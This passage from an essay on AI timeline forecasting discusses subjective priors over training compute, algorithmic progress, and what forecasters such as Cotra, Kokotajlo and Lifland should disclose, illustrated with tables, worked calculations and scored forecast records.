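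The essay also quotes a criticism by Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, that a subjectivist should welcome. Cotra spread her belief about C over many orders of magnitude but used single values for core quantities such as algorithmic efficiency. A single value is also a prior, with all the probability at one point, and hardly anybody would hold it on reflection. Cotra had admitted that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other part of the model. If she had given the rate of algorithmic progress a distribution as wide as her doubts, the forecast would have given early dates more probability.

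Cotra's own view has changed considerably. By 2022 her median was 2040. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) interprets an outside assessment of Anthropic as showing that AI has already made the company's progress at least twice as fast as its best previous sustained rate. She adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

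### Six orders of magnitude or twelve

The philosopher Daniel Kokotajlo challenged Cotra's prior over C. In his 2021 essay *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* (an OOM is an order of magnitude), he imagines that a fairy makes every computer a trillion times faster in 2016. Developers could then train systems with 10^35 operations instead of 10^23, using only the ideas available by 2020. He describes five things they might build, including a network the size of a human brain that learns to play 30,000 video games and reads the whole internet. He then asks how likely it is that something transformative would appear by the end of 2020.

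This is the same question as whether C, with 2020's methods, is at most 10^35. Cotra's distribution implies a probability of about 50 per cent. Kokotajlo's was 90 per cent, and he said it would have been 99 if he had ignored other people's opinions and his own possible blind spots. He estimated that moving from 50 to 80 per cent would make Cotra's median date roughly ten years earlier.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who had written a report on the risk of power-seeking AI, tried the exercise and arrived at about 65 per cent. He gave 35 per cent to scaled-up versions of existing language models being enough. If they were not, he gave 40 per cent to longer-horizon training of the game-playing kind, and if that failed too, 10 per cent to anything else:

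0.35 + 0.65 × 0.4 + 0.39 × 0.1 ≈ 0.65

He worried that the thought experiment was persuasive partly because a trillion is such a large number, and asked how well it would have worked in earlier decades. Kokotajlo replied that a trillion was just a number to him. His confidence came from trends in how models improved with scale, which a forecaster in 2010 would not have had.

Kokotajlo and Carlsmith then disagreed about the shape of the distribution. Kokotajlo had argued that anyone who gives at least 80 per cent probability to twelve more orders of magnitude of compute being enough should give at least 40 per cent to six. Carlsmith objected that this seemed to require a log-uniform distribution over the twelve orders, a much stronger claim than that the distribution should not have a sharp spike near the top. In reply, Kokotajlo drew the least spiky curve he could with 80 per cent of its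 area below twelve, and pointed out that it still had to fall steeply above twelve.

A rough calculation shows why the 80 per cent matters. Suppose a person reserves 10 per cent for the possibility that no realistic amount of compute would be enough. If she puts 80 per cent below twelve orders of magnitude, only 10 per cent remains for everything above. Her density at twelve can then be no higher than 2 per cent per order if it is to decline steadily to zero over the next ten orders. Most of the 80 per cent must therefore lie under a hump that has nearly ended by twelve, which puts a good deal of it below six. If she instead puts 65 per cent below twelve, 25 per cent remains above, and her density at twelve can be as high as 5 per cent per order, so she has much more freedom to put her belief between six and twelve.

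Carlsmith then found that he had misread the premise as a general rule that a person should give six orders of magnitude at least half the probability she gives twelve. He accepted something close to Kokotajlo's claim for someone who gives 80 per cent to twelve orders, and Kokotajlo agreed that someone with a lower figure could put relatively little below six. Carlsmith's own credences were 25 per cent within six orders and 65 per cent within twelve, or about 4.2 per cent per order for the first six and 6.7 per cent per order for the next six. A log-uniform prior with the same total would put 32.5 per cent within six.

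The exchange went well because the two men gave numbers at two points on the scale. At one point, their numbers were 65 and 90 per cent, which on its own sounds like a modest disagreement. The second number showed that Carlsmith's belief rose with the order of magnitude. It led him to a probability of about 20 per cent by 2030, after he subtracted 5 points for the practical work of engineering and gathering data. Kokotajlo, whose probability was 50 per cent, thought the difference unimportant for most decisions, while Carlsmith thought it could well matter.

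### Whether compute is the right variable

All these distributions describe how much compute developers need with the methods of a given year. If the methods improve quickly, a belief about compute may tell us much less than it seems to. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* in December 2026 that algorithmic progress had dominated recent growth in model capabilities. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations.

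Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that three successive Claude models had nearly the same loss after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, yet scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capability. The later gains came from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training rewards its successes. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining result than the company's reasoning model o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. A forecaster who relied on the relation between compute and loss would have missed these gains. Compute may still have contributed to them, since reinforcement learning uses it too.

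The disclosure is limited evidence. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) notes that the 10^26 figure includes reinforcement learning, but Vladimir Nesov comments there that a claim about "most" models leaves room for the largest ones to have used more. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that compute tracks the frontier less well than outsiders expect but remains an important foundation of AI research.

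A log-uniform forecaster has to account for C falling as methods improve. Suppose her prior is log-uniform between 10^26 and 10^36 operations with 2026 methods, and she asks whether a run of 10^28 operations in 2031 would be enough. If methods did not improve, the probability would be 0.2. But nobody knows the rate of progress well. An older estimate, by Ho and colleagues, is that the compute needed for a fixed capability falls threefold a year. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) puts the recent rate between 16-fold and 60-fold a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80 per cent interval from twofold to fiftyfold.

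| Yearly gain from better methods | What 10^28 operations in 2031 are worth in 2026 terms | Probability that they are enough |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 10^29.5 | 0.35 |
| 3-fold | 10^30.4 | 0.44 |
| 10-fold | 10^33 | 0.70 |
| 50-fold | 10^36.5 | 1 |

Compounded over five years, the interval from twofold to fiftyfold covers seven orders of magnitude, nearly as many as her whole range for C. Her opinion about algorithms affects the forecast about as much as her choice of a logarithmic scale does. The estimates also describe how fast developers reduce the compute needed for things that AI systems can already do. Progress towards new capabilities might be slower, as Cotra feared, or faster.

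Dividing every compute requirement by ten moves the prior down by one order of magnitude without changing its shape. But some innovations help more at larger scales. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) separates improvements that help even small models from those whose benefits emerge only as compute rises. *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes an experiment in which replacing an older network design with a modern transformer saved a factor of 6.3 at 10^15 operations and a factor of 26 at 3 × 10^16. Extrapolated to 10^23 operations, the saving would exceed a factor of 20,000, though no models near that scale were tested.

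Suppose such an innovation reduces a requirement of 10^26 operations to 10^25, and one of 10^36 to 10^31, with the exponent changing steadily in between. The forecaster's prior is still flat, but it now covers six orders of magnitude instead of ten, so each factor of ten in compute has a probability of 1/6 instead of 1/10. If the saving grew unevenly, a prior that was flat under the old methods would not be flat under the new ones, even though her opinion had not changed. She therefore has to say which year's methods her flat prior assumes. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) thinks the effect on estimates of progress is small if companies measure their gains every few months, as he guesses they do, and he asks them to publish the data.

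Algorithms and compute are hard to separate because researchers need compute to test their ideas. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a model in which the rate of software progress is proportional to research labour to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45, so doubling research compute multiplies the rate of progress by 2^0.45, or about 1.37. Growth in compute may therefore have driven some of the gains that Kaplan credits to algorithms, through thousands of experiments rather than one large training run. This supports keeping compute in a forecast, but it casts doubt on whether the size of the largest run is the right quantity to track.

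A forecaster can instead be log-uniform over effective compute, the natural repair, which counts both kinds of progress in one number. But this makes her claim less clear. Somebody could carry out and check a training run of 10^33 operations, but nobody will ever carry out the run described by "the equivalent of 10^33 operations with 2026 methods", because by the time developers could afford it they would be using better methods. A bet on that run would never pay out to either side, so it fails de Finetti's requirement that people can verify the event. A bet on whether a run of 10^28 physical operations will produce the capability by the end of 2031 could be settled, but to price it she has to combine her belief about C with a belief about algorithms.

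## What AI forecasters should disclose about their priors

AI forecasters should disclose their priors because they publish forecasts in the hope that governments, companies and the public will act on them. Most of those readers hold different priors, or have never formed one, and they can't make much use of somebody else's belief until they know more about it. A forecaster who keeps her prior to herself has no such obligation. Nor does the obligation follow from subjectivism alone, since a forecaster can be coherent while telling people nothing or even lying to them.

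### Decisions for people who disagree

De Finetti proposed his "multisubjective" theory in 1951 for people who hold different priors. In what he called a "unisubjective" decision, a person needs only her own prior and Bayes's theorem. For a group, he suggested comparing policies through each member's eyes. Write r(F, δ) for the loss that policy δ would bring if F were true. Member h, whose prior is ξₕ, prefers policy δ′ to policy δ″ if

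∫ r(F, δ′) dξₕ < ∫ r(F, δ″) dξₕ

A member of the group averages each policy's losses over all the possibilities, weighted by her own prior, and prefers the policy with the lower average. One policy is better for the group than another if every member prefers it. De Finetti wanted to find the policies that no other policy beats in this way.

Suppose a ministry is considering how to prepare for an AI capability that may appear once developers can afford 10^31 operations. If it appears and the ministry has no plan, the damage will be $100 million. A basic plan costs $5 million and reduces the damage to $40 million. A full plan costs $20 million and prevents the damage. The expected cost, in millions of dollars, depends on whose prior the ministry uses:

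| Policy | Flat on C (0.00001) | The sceptic (0.25) | Log-uniform (0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No plan | 0.001 | 25 | 50 |
| Basic plan | 5 | 15 | 25 |
| Full plan | 20 | 20 | 20 |

Each forecaster prefers a different policy, so de Finetti's comparison rules out none of the policies. But if nobody believes the prior that is flat on C, and an analyst included it only because her software offered it, the ministry can ignore that column. Both remaining forecasters prefer a basic plan to no plan, so the ministry only has to choose between the two plans. De Finetti noted that a conclusion is weak if it has to hold for every possible prior, and that restricting the set of priors strengthens it. The ministry can't restrict the set sensibly unless it knows which priors are real people's opinions.

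In 1974 de Finetti wrote that a prior should express the analyst's own opinion, somebody else's, or a sample of different people's opinions, and that the analyst should say which it is and why she chose it. The other person might be the decision-maker or an adviser. A sample of opinions shows how far the conclusion depends on the prior. De Finetti thought that an analyst who refuses to choose a prior often ends up using one anyway, and that this prior is then the opinion of an unnamed "Mr Somebody" who may not exist.

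### What a reader needs to know

Every published prior should come with a date and the name of the person who holds it. Without a name, readers can't tell a belief from a software default, and a team can publish a compromise that none of its members accepts. For example, if one author gives 10^31 operations a probability of 0.1 and another gives 0.9, their average of 0.5 is neither author's opinion and hides a disagreement that a government would want to know about. Gelman and Hennig also want analysts to acknowledge their own position, goals and experience. That seems reasonable for AI forecasting, since some forecasters have worked for AI companies and some campaign to slow those companies down.

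The forecaster should then say whether she believes the shape of her prior or chose it for convenience. De Finetti accepted simple shapes as long as they roughly match what the person thinks. Suppose her real opinion peaks near 10^31, like the prior built from two independent factors, but she uses the flat one because it is easier to explain. Her published probability for 10^27 is 0.1, although she believes 0.02. If she says she chose the flat shape for convenience, readers will know not to rely on it near the ends of the range.

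The scale, shape and endpoints of a prior need separate reasons, because a sound argument for one can easily be mistaken for a defence of the whole. Evidence that AI improves steadily with each factor of ten in compute may support a logarithmic scale, but it doesn't justify stopping at 10^36. Someone who extends the log-uniform prior to 10^46 gives a probability of 0.25 that 10^31 operations would be enough. The sceptic also gives 0.25, but she stops at 10^36 and thinks the higher orders of magnitude more likely. She is certain that 10^36 would be enough, while the other forecaster gives that a probability of only 0.5. A critic needs to know which choice produced the 0.25 before she can argue with it.

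Few people have intuitions about a probability density over training compute, but many more can judge whether a training run of 10^28 operations in 2031 will produce a model that passes a particular test. If the forecaster states consequences of her prior in this form, readers can check it much as Davidson checked Laplace's rule. She also has to describe the test, because otherwise people who seem to disagree about C may just be thinking of different capabilities.

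Readers should be able to replace the forecaster's prior with their own, so they need to separate what she believed beforehand from what her evidence added. Suppose she announces a probability of 0.4 for some claim. By Bayes's theorem, her evidence multiplied her prior odds by some factor, and a reader who trusts her evidence should multiply his own prior odds by the same factor.

| Her prior | Factor from her evidence | Where a reader who began at 0.5 should end |
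|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 6 | 0.86 |
| 0.01 | 66 | 0.985 |

If she publishes only the 0.4, the reader can't tell which row he is in, and if he adopts that number, he adopts her prior along with her evidence.

The forecaster should also list any changes she made to her prior after running her model. Readers can then look for a pattern in the changes, even though they can't see whether her motive was honest. If five revisions all brought the forecast back to her earlier headline figure, readers would have reason to ask why she made them.

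A forecaster should also write down her forecast before the outcome is known, so that nobody has to rely on her memory, or her critics', of what she predicted. The record has to include more than one point of the distribution, because someone whose median is 2030 may think 2027 is the most likely single year.

### Reporting standards in statistics

Statisticians have arrived at similar rules, largely so that others can check and reproduce their results. Kruschke (2021) wrote the detailed *Bayesian Analysis Reporting Guidelines* because earlier surveys had found that published analyses often left out important information. *Improving statistical reporting in psychology* tells researchers to state the mathematical form and parameter values of every prior and explain why they chose it. It also tells them to repeat the analysis with other reasonable priors where feasible and report how the conclusions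 change.

*The JASP guidelines for conducting and reporting a Bayesian analysis*, written for users of a free statistics program, recommends justifying the choice of prior, "especially for informed priors", which draw on outside knowledge. Informed priors do give a researcher more room to steer the result, but a subjectivist would put at least as much emphasis on default priors, because the person using one may not believe it.

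Researchers don't always follow such rules. *Uptake of Bayesian robust information borrowing in Phase II clinical trials* examined 37 articles. Of these, 27 included a reason for the prior, but only 21 included its parameter values, so readers of at least six articles were given a reason for a prior they could not reconstruct. Only 11 included a test of whether a different prior would have changed the results. In a clinical trial, data from patients can correct a poor prior, but a forecaster of unbuilt AI systems has much less data to correct hers.

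De Finetti's rule adds the question of whose opinion the prior is, and formal elicitation protocols address it carefully. In the well-known Sheffield Elicitation Framework, a facilitator gives several experts the same evidence and asks each to write down a few probabilities in private. The experts then discuss their answers and agree on a distribution that a rational, impartial observer might hold after listening to them. The private answers fit de Finetti's rule well because each is a particular expert's opinion. The agreed distribution is attributed to a hypothetical observer, rather like Mr Somebody, so the experts' separate answers are worth publishing alongside it.

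### Cotra's spreadsheet

Cotra did much of this in 2020. She presented the weights as her own, gave a reason for each anchor, admitted that other people's intuitions might differ, and released a spreadsheet in which readers could replace her opinions with theirs. They can change the weight on any anchor, move an anchor up or down by orders of magnitude, and enter their own figures for spending, hardware prices and how fast better methods reduce the compute required.

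A reader who thinks Cotra underrated the short-horizon anchor can adapt the forecast to her own view by changing that anchor's weight in the spreadsheet, without writing a model. Suppose she doubles it from 20 to 40. The weights no longer add up to 100, but the spreadsheet allows this. After rescaling, the anchors with medians of 10^33 operations or less have a combined probability of about 45 per cent, up from 35 per cent.

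The spreadsheet was less helpful to a reader who was unsure of a value than to one who had a different value in mind. Cotra was most wrong about how long better methods take to halve the compute requirement, and for each anchor, the spreadsheet holds this time in one cell. A reader who thinks it might be eight months or three years can try both, but she can't enter her uncertainty and see how it affects the whole forecast.

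### AI 2027 and its critics

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published AI 2027, a scenario in which AI takes over coding and then AI research during 2027. The quantitative timelines model published with it relied on measurements of AI systems' "time horizon" by METR, a nonprofit evaluator. A system's time horizon is the length of the coding tasks it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the tasks take people. The time horizon had been doubling every few months, and the model extrapolated it to the point where AI would outperform the best human coders.

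They gave a probability of 40 to 45 per cent to growth faster than exponential, in which each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes time T, all the doublings together take

T + 0.9T + 0.81T + … = T / (1 − 0.9) = 10T

If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon becomes infinite after ten times the length of the first doubling. With a first doubling of four months, an AI that needs ten doublings takes 40 × (1 − 0.9^10), or about 26 months. An AI with a horizon 65,000 times shorter needs 26 doublings but takes only about 37 months. At a steady four months per doubling, the two would take 40 and 104 months.

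Critics who ran the code complained that this assumption largely determined the earlier half of the forecast, regardless of what AI systems could do at the time. The assumption appeared in a table and a supplementary note, but not in the summary. Eli Lifland, a co-author, agreed that it should have been more prominent and that the model probably behaved wrongly when the starting horizon was very short. He also argued that nobody can forecast AGI without guessing at some important parameters, and that publishing a model full of guesses shows the forecasters' reasoning better than a vague justification would.

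Lifland was right about the guesses, since a critic who prefers steady exponential growth also has an opinion about the trend. But the critics' best point was about emphasis. Readers would naturally assume that a forecast built on measurements of AI systems depended heavily on those measurements, so the summary needed to correct that impression by including the result of changing the starting horizon.

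The authors did not know about some of what they failed to disclose. The AI Futures Project later reported that the 2025 model contained an implicit assumption, which its authors had not noticed, that software improvements would not get harder to find. The model also had a bug in its estimate of how much AI would help researchers before AI could fully automate coding. Forecasters can't list assumptions they don't know they have made, but if they publish their code, other people can look for those assumptions.

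A graph that AI 2027's forecasters shared was also wrong. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared it with METR's newer measurements. The time horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace in a central run of the forecasters' model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve on the graph. Readers who relied on the graph would have concluded that AI was well behind schedule, when it was roughly on schedule according to the model.

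### The later models

The replacement model of December 2025 came with much fuller disclosure, which stated that only some of the parameters rested on data and called the rest "intuitive guesses" that visitors to the website could change. Each author published a separate forecast and distinguished the model's output from what he believed all things considered. Lifland's parameters gave a median of late 2030 for the full automation of coding. He moved this to mid-2032, mainly because the model might contain undiscovered mistakes and a shortage of training data might slow progress. He also moved his 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085.

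The authors were equally open about why the new model gave later dates than the old one. The median for full coding automation had moved back by roughly three to five years, more because of changes to the model than because of new evidence. Readers most need to hear about revisions of this kind.

Kokotajlo kept the model's median but widened his distribution in both directions. He added that he had private information that suggested somewhat earlier dates. Readers could not examine this information or judge how much it should change their views, but his disclosure let them decide for themselves whether to trust him.

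In April 2026 his median for coding automation moved again, from late 2029 to mid-2028. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, listed the reasons. METR had revised its measurements, newer models had continued the fast trend, and Kokotajlo had shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He had also lowered the time horizon he thought necessary from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At a steady four months per doubling, this last change alone is worth

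4 × log₂ 3 ≈ 6.3 months

A reader who was less impressed can put the six months back and keep the rest of the revision.

The August update made substitution easier still. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* includes a model with only three inputs. One is the factor by which AI now speeds up coding, another is the time in which the excess of this factor over 1 doubles, and the last is the factor that would amount to full automation. Kokotajlo's medians were 2, five months and 20. The excess must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19, or about 4.2, doublings. He cited evidence for a range of present speed-ups, and a reader can try them with his other two inputs:

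| Present speed-up | Basis | Months needed | Full automation of coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | Top of the range in a METR study, which METR thought biased downwards | 33 | May 2029 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's median | 21 | May 2028 |
| 4 | Average in a survey of Anthropic staff | 13 | September 2027 |

Kokotajlo also disclosed that he chose five months partly out of deference to Lifland and another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, although the staff surveys suggested a shorter figure. Without that disclosure, a reader who saw Kokotajlo and Lifland agree might count their forecasts as two independent estimates.

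The same update gives three points on each author's distribution for the full automation of coding:

| Author | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The medians are within about two years of each other, but the 90th percentiles are forty years apart. Somebody planning a pension system would learn more from the 90th percentiles than from the medians. The dates also rest on the stated assumption that developers go as fast as is technically feasible, so a government that intends to slow them down can't read the table as a plain prediction.

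Less than three months later, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred that AI had multiplied the pace of progress by 1.7. They reported that even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, had given a probability of less than 4 per cent to a multiplier that high by November 2026. All of them now think that AI will probably match the best human researchers in 2027. They could say how surprised they were only because they had published a full probability distribution in August.

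For one of their new forecasts, Lifland and colleagues kept the old model and discarded every simulated future that did not match METR's estimate. This is ordinary updating, but it leaves a forecast based on less than 4 per cent of the original simulations. Forecasters usually focus on the middle of a distribution, so the remaining simulations may come from the part of the prior they had thought about least. Lifland and colleagues looked for explanations of the model's failure and said they had reached no firm conclusion. They also compared the result with several simpler extrapolations, most of which gave somewhat later dates.

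### A disclosure for the log-uniform prior

None of these forecasters used the log-uniform prior from 10^26 to 10^36 operations. Somebody who did could tell readers most of what they need in about 150 words:

> I, Ann Reed, hold this prior as of 5 December 2026. C is the number of operations needed, with 2026 methods, to train a model that passes the attached test. I assume C lies between 10^26 and 10^36 and give each factor of ten in that range a probability of 0.1. I count in factors of ten because past improvements have roughly followed them. I spread the probability evenly for convenience, though I think the middle is more likely than the ends. I set the lower limit at 10^26 because runs of that size have failed the test. The upper limit is a guess. This prior gives a probability of 0.5 that 10^31 operations would be enough, though I could accept 0.4 to 0.6. Raising the upper limit to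 10^46 would halve that probability. I first tried an upper limit of 10^41, which gave 0.33, less than I believed. Allowing for uncertain progress in methods, I give a probability of 0.6 that a run of 10^28 operations in 2031 would pass. I used no private information. Readers can enter other priors in the attached spreadsheet.

A critic can find several openings here. She might accept the logarithmic scale and attack the top of the range, which Reed admits is a guess. She might ask whether Reed lowered the top from 10^41 because 0.33 really was less than she believed, or because she had already promised somebody an early date. She can also work out what Reed assumed about methods. Reed gave equal weight to yearly gains of twofold, threefold, tenfold and fiftyfold, which lead to probabilities of 0.35, 0.44, 0.70 and 1 for the 2031 run and average about 0.6. A critic who thinks twofold much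 the most likely will want a lower figure. (Reed should put those weights in the spreadsheet.)

A bet could settle only the forecast for 2031, and the two sides would have to call the bet off if nobody attempted such a run that year.

### Whether disclosure helps

Disclosure can make a guess look more scientific by giving it a table, a website and an account of how its author arrived at it. The August 2026 update shows how this can affect the forecasters too. They used three methods to forecast when coding would be automated, found that all three gave similar dates, and took this as a somewhat encouraging sign that the forecast was robust, though they stressed that they were still very uncertain. By November, events had departed sharply from their model's predictions. Three methods that the same people choose and calibrate can share the same mistake.

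A guess would still carry authority if it were hidden. De Finetti complained that the statistician I. J. Good provoked a bitter dispute when he tried to put a number on his belief in Bode's law, a supposed pattern in the planets' distances from the sun. De Finetti thought that an eminent scientist's unexplained preference for a theory usually meets no such resistance. An influential person who says "AGI is close" also has a prior, but her listeners cannot check it.

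A more practical worry is that people don't read long lists of assumptions. In January 2026 several newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had postponed his forecast. According to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), the newspapers had mistaken the date on the model's website for his, although a note in the top left corner identified the parameters as Lifland's. They had also compared 2027, the year the authors had thought most likely, with medians from the new model. Kokotajlo's own median for AGI had moved about two and a half years, from 2028 to the end of 2030.

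The group responded by making Kokotajlo's parameters the default and publishing a dated history of both men's medians. The new default was probably more effective, because it helps people who never read notes. Forecasters can help the same people by putting their most important assumption next to the headline figure and the rest in an appendix. That assumption would have been the chance of faster-than-exponential growth for AI 2027, and it is the top of the range for Reed.

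Other critics of these models object to publishing a single distribution at all. If a modeller hesitates between 40 and 50 for some parameter and can give no reason for preferring either, they think she should keep both values and everything in between, because picking 45 would claim more than she knows. Defenders answer that nobody thinks the parameters are exact, and that a model is useful because it shows how the considerations fit together. The critics reply that a range would show this too, and more honestly. They accept that some values can be ruled out, since a modeller who can't choose between 40 and 50 may still have good grounds for rejecting 400.

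De Finetti was closer to these critics than his reputation suggests. He called overly precise estimates "obviously silly" and thought it valuable to say that a probability was between 20 and 30 per cent. Reed's "0.4 to 0.6" follows his example. But ranges become hard to use in a large model. If a forecast is the product of ten numbers, and each could be half or double its central value, the product can vary by a factor of 4^10, or about a million. Nobody expects all ten numbers to be at their limits together, but the forecaster needs a distribution to say how unlikely that is. A sensible compromise is to publish one distribution for the calculation and show how the headline figure changes when the two or three most doubtful inputs take other values the forecaster would accept.

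### What a scored record reveals

De Finetti approvingly quoted the economist D. B. Suits, who held that forecasters learn most from analysing their failures. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared AI forecasts from the previous 18 months with what had happened and found many such failures. Superforecasters, who have the best records in predicting geopolitical events, had underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

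Todd included his own forecasts. He had expected AI to score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and it reached 94 per cent by September. He had given AI a 7 per cent chance of solving a major open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, by the end of 2027. OpenAI published an AI-generated, computer-checked solution to one in September 2026. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher had expected AI to solve such a problem in about 2054.

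A record like this can show which of two people did better. Under the quadratic rule, Todd's 7 per cent receives a penalty of 0.93², or 0.86, while a forecast of 50 per cent would have received 0.25. It is harder to conclude that 7 per cent was an unreasonable belief, because events with that probability should still happen about one time in fourteen.

Several forecasts together tell us more, if we know what the forecaster meant by them. By Todd's count, three of his five formal forecasts fell within his intervals, and the other two were much too slow. If he had meant each interval to have an 80 per cent chance of containing the truth, and the outcomes were independent, he should have expected two or more misses with probability

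1 − 0.8^5 − 5 × 0.2 × 0.8^4 ≈ 0.26

That would be unremarkable. With 90 per cent intervals, the probability would be only 0.08. The outcomes were also not independent, because faster progress in AI tends to raise scores on every benchmark at once, so two misses in the same direction may reflect a single mistake.

A forecast's overall score also depends on how the scorer combines the results for individual predictions. Lifland and Kokotajlo graded AI 2027's quantitative predictions in February 2026. When they first grouped the predictions into categories, they found that progress was 58 to 66 per cent of the predicted pace. Across individual predictions, the mean was 75 per cent and the median 84 per cent. They explained why they preferred the grouped figure, but a less scrupulous forecaster could have chosen whichever figure made the forecast look best.

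Todd's explanation of his errors reveals more about his priors than the scores do. In early 2025 he could not tell whether a recent acceleration would last or progress would return to its older, slower trend, and he often put his forecast halfway between the two. Someone who gives each trend an even chance has a prior with two peaks, and the point halfway between them may be one of the values she thinks least likely. Readers could not have inferred this from the single figure of 32 per cent.

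Todd's other mistake was about scale. He had not fully appreciated that when progress is steady on a logarithmic curve, a rise from 2 to 4 per cent on a benchmark is as large a step as a rise from 10 to 20. He had been thinking of something closer to a rise from 10 to 12. This mistake, which again involves the choice between a quantity and its logarithm, made his forecasts too low. He identified both mistakes himself after the fact, so his account may be neater than his reasoning was. If he had written down his scale and his two trends at the time, readers could check it. Lifland's record has a similar gap. His median for AGI had fallen to 2038 by January 2024 and to 2035 by the middle of that year, but he wrote in 2026 that he had forgotten exactly why.

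A record of dates is even weaker evidence about a prior over training compute. Suppose one forecaster has a median of 10^31 operations for C and expects only physical compute to grow, at 3.6-fold a year. Another has a median of 10^35.3 and expects effective compute to grow 10.7-fold a year. Starting from 10^26, both arrive at a median date nine years away. If the capability appears on that date, they will receive the same credit, although their medians for C differ by a factor of about 20,000. To tell them apart, a scorer would need to know how much compute the successful run had used and how far methods had improved. Developers seldom publish such figures. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo's best guess was that no leading company had done a substantially larger training run than the one for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released a year earlier, but they had too little information to rule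 out a larger one.
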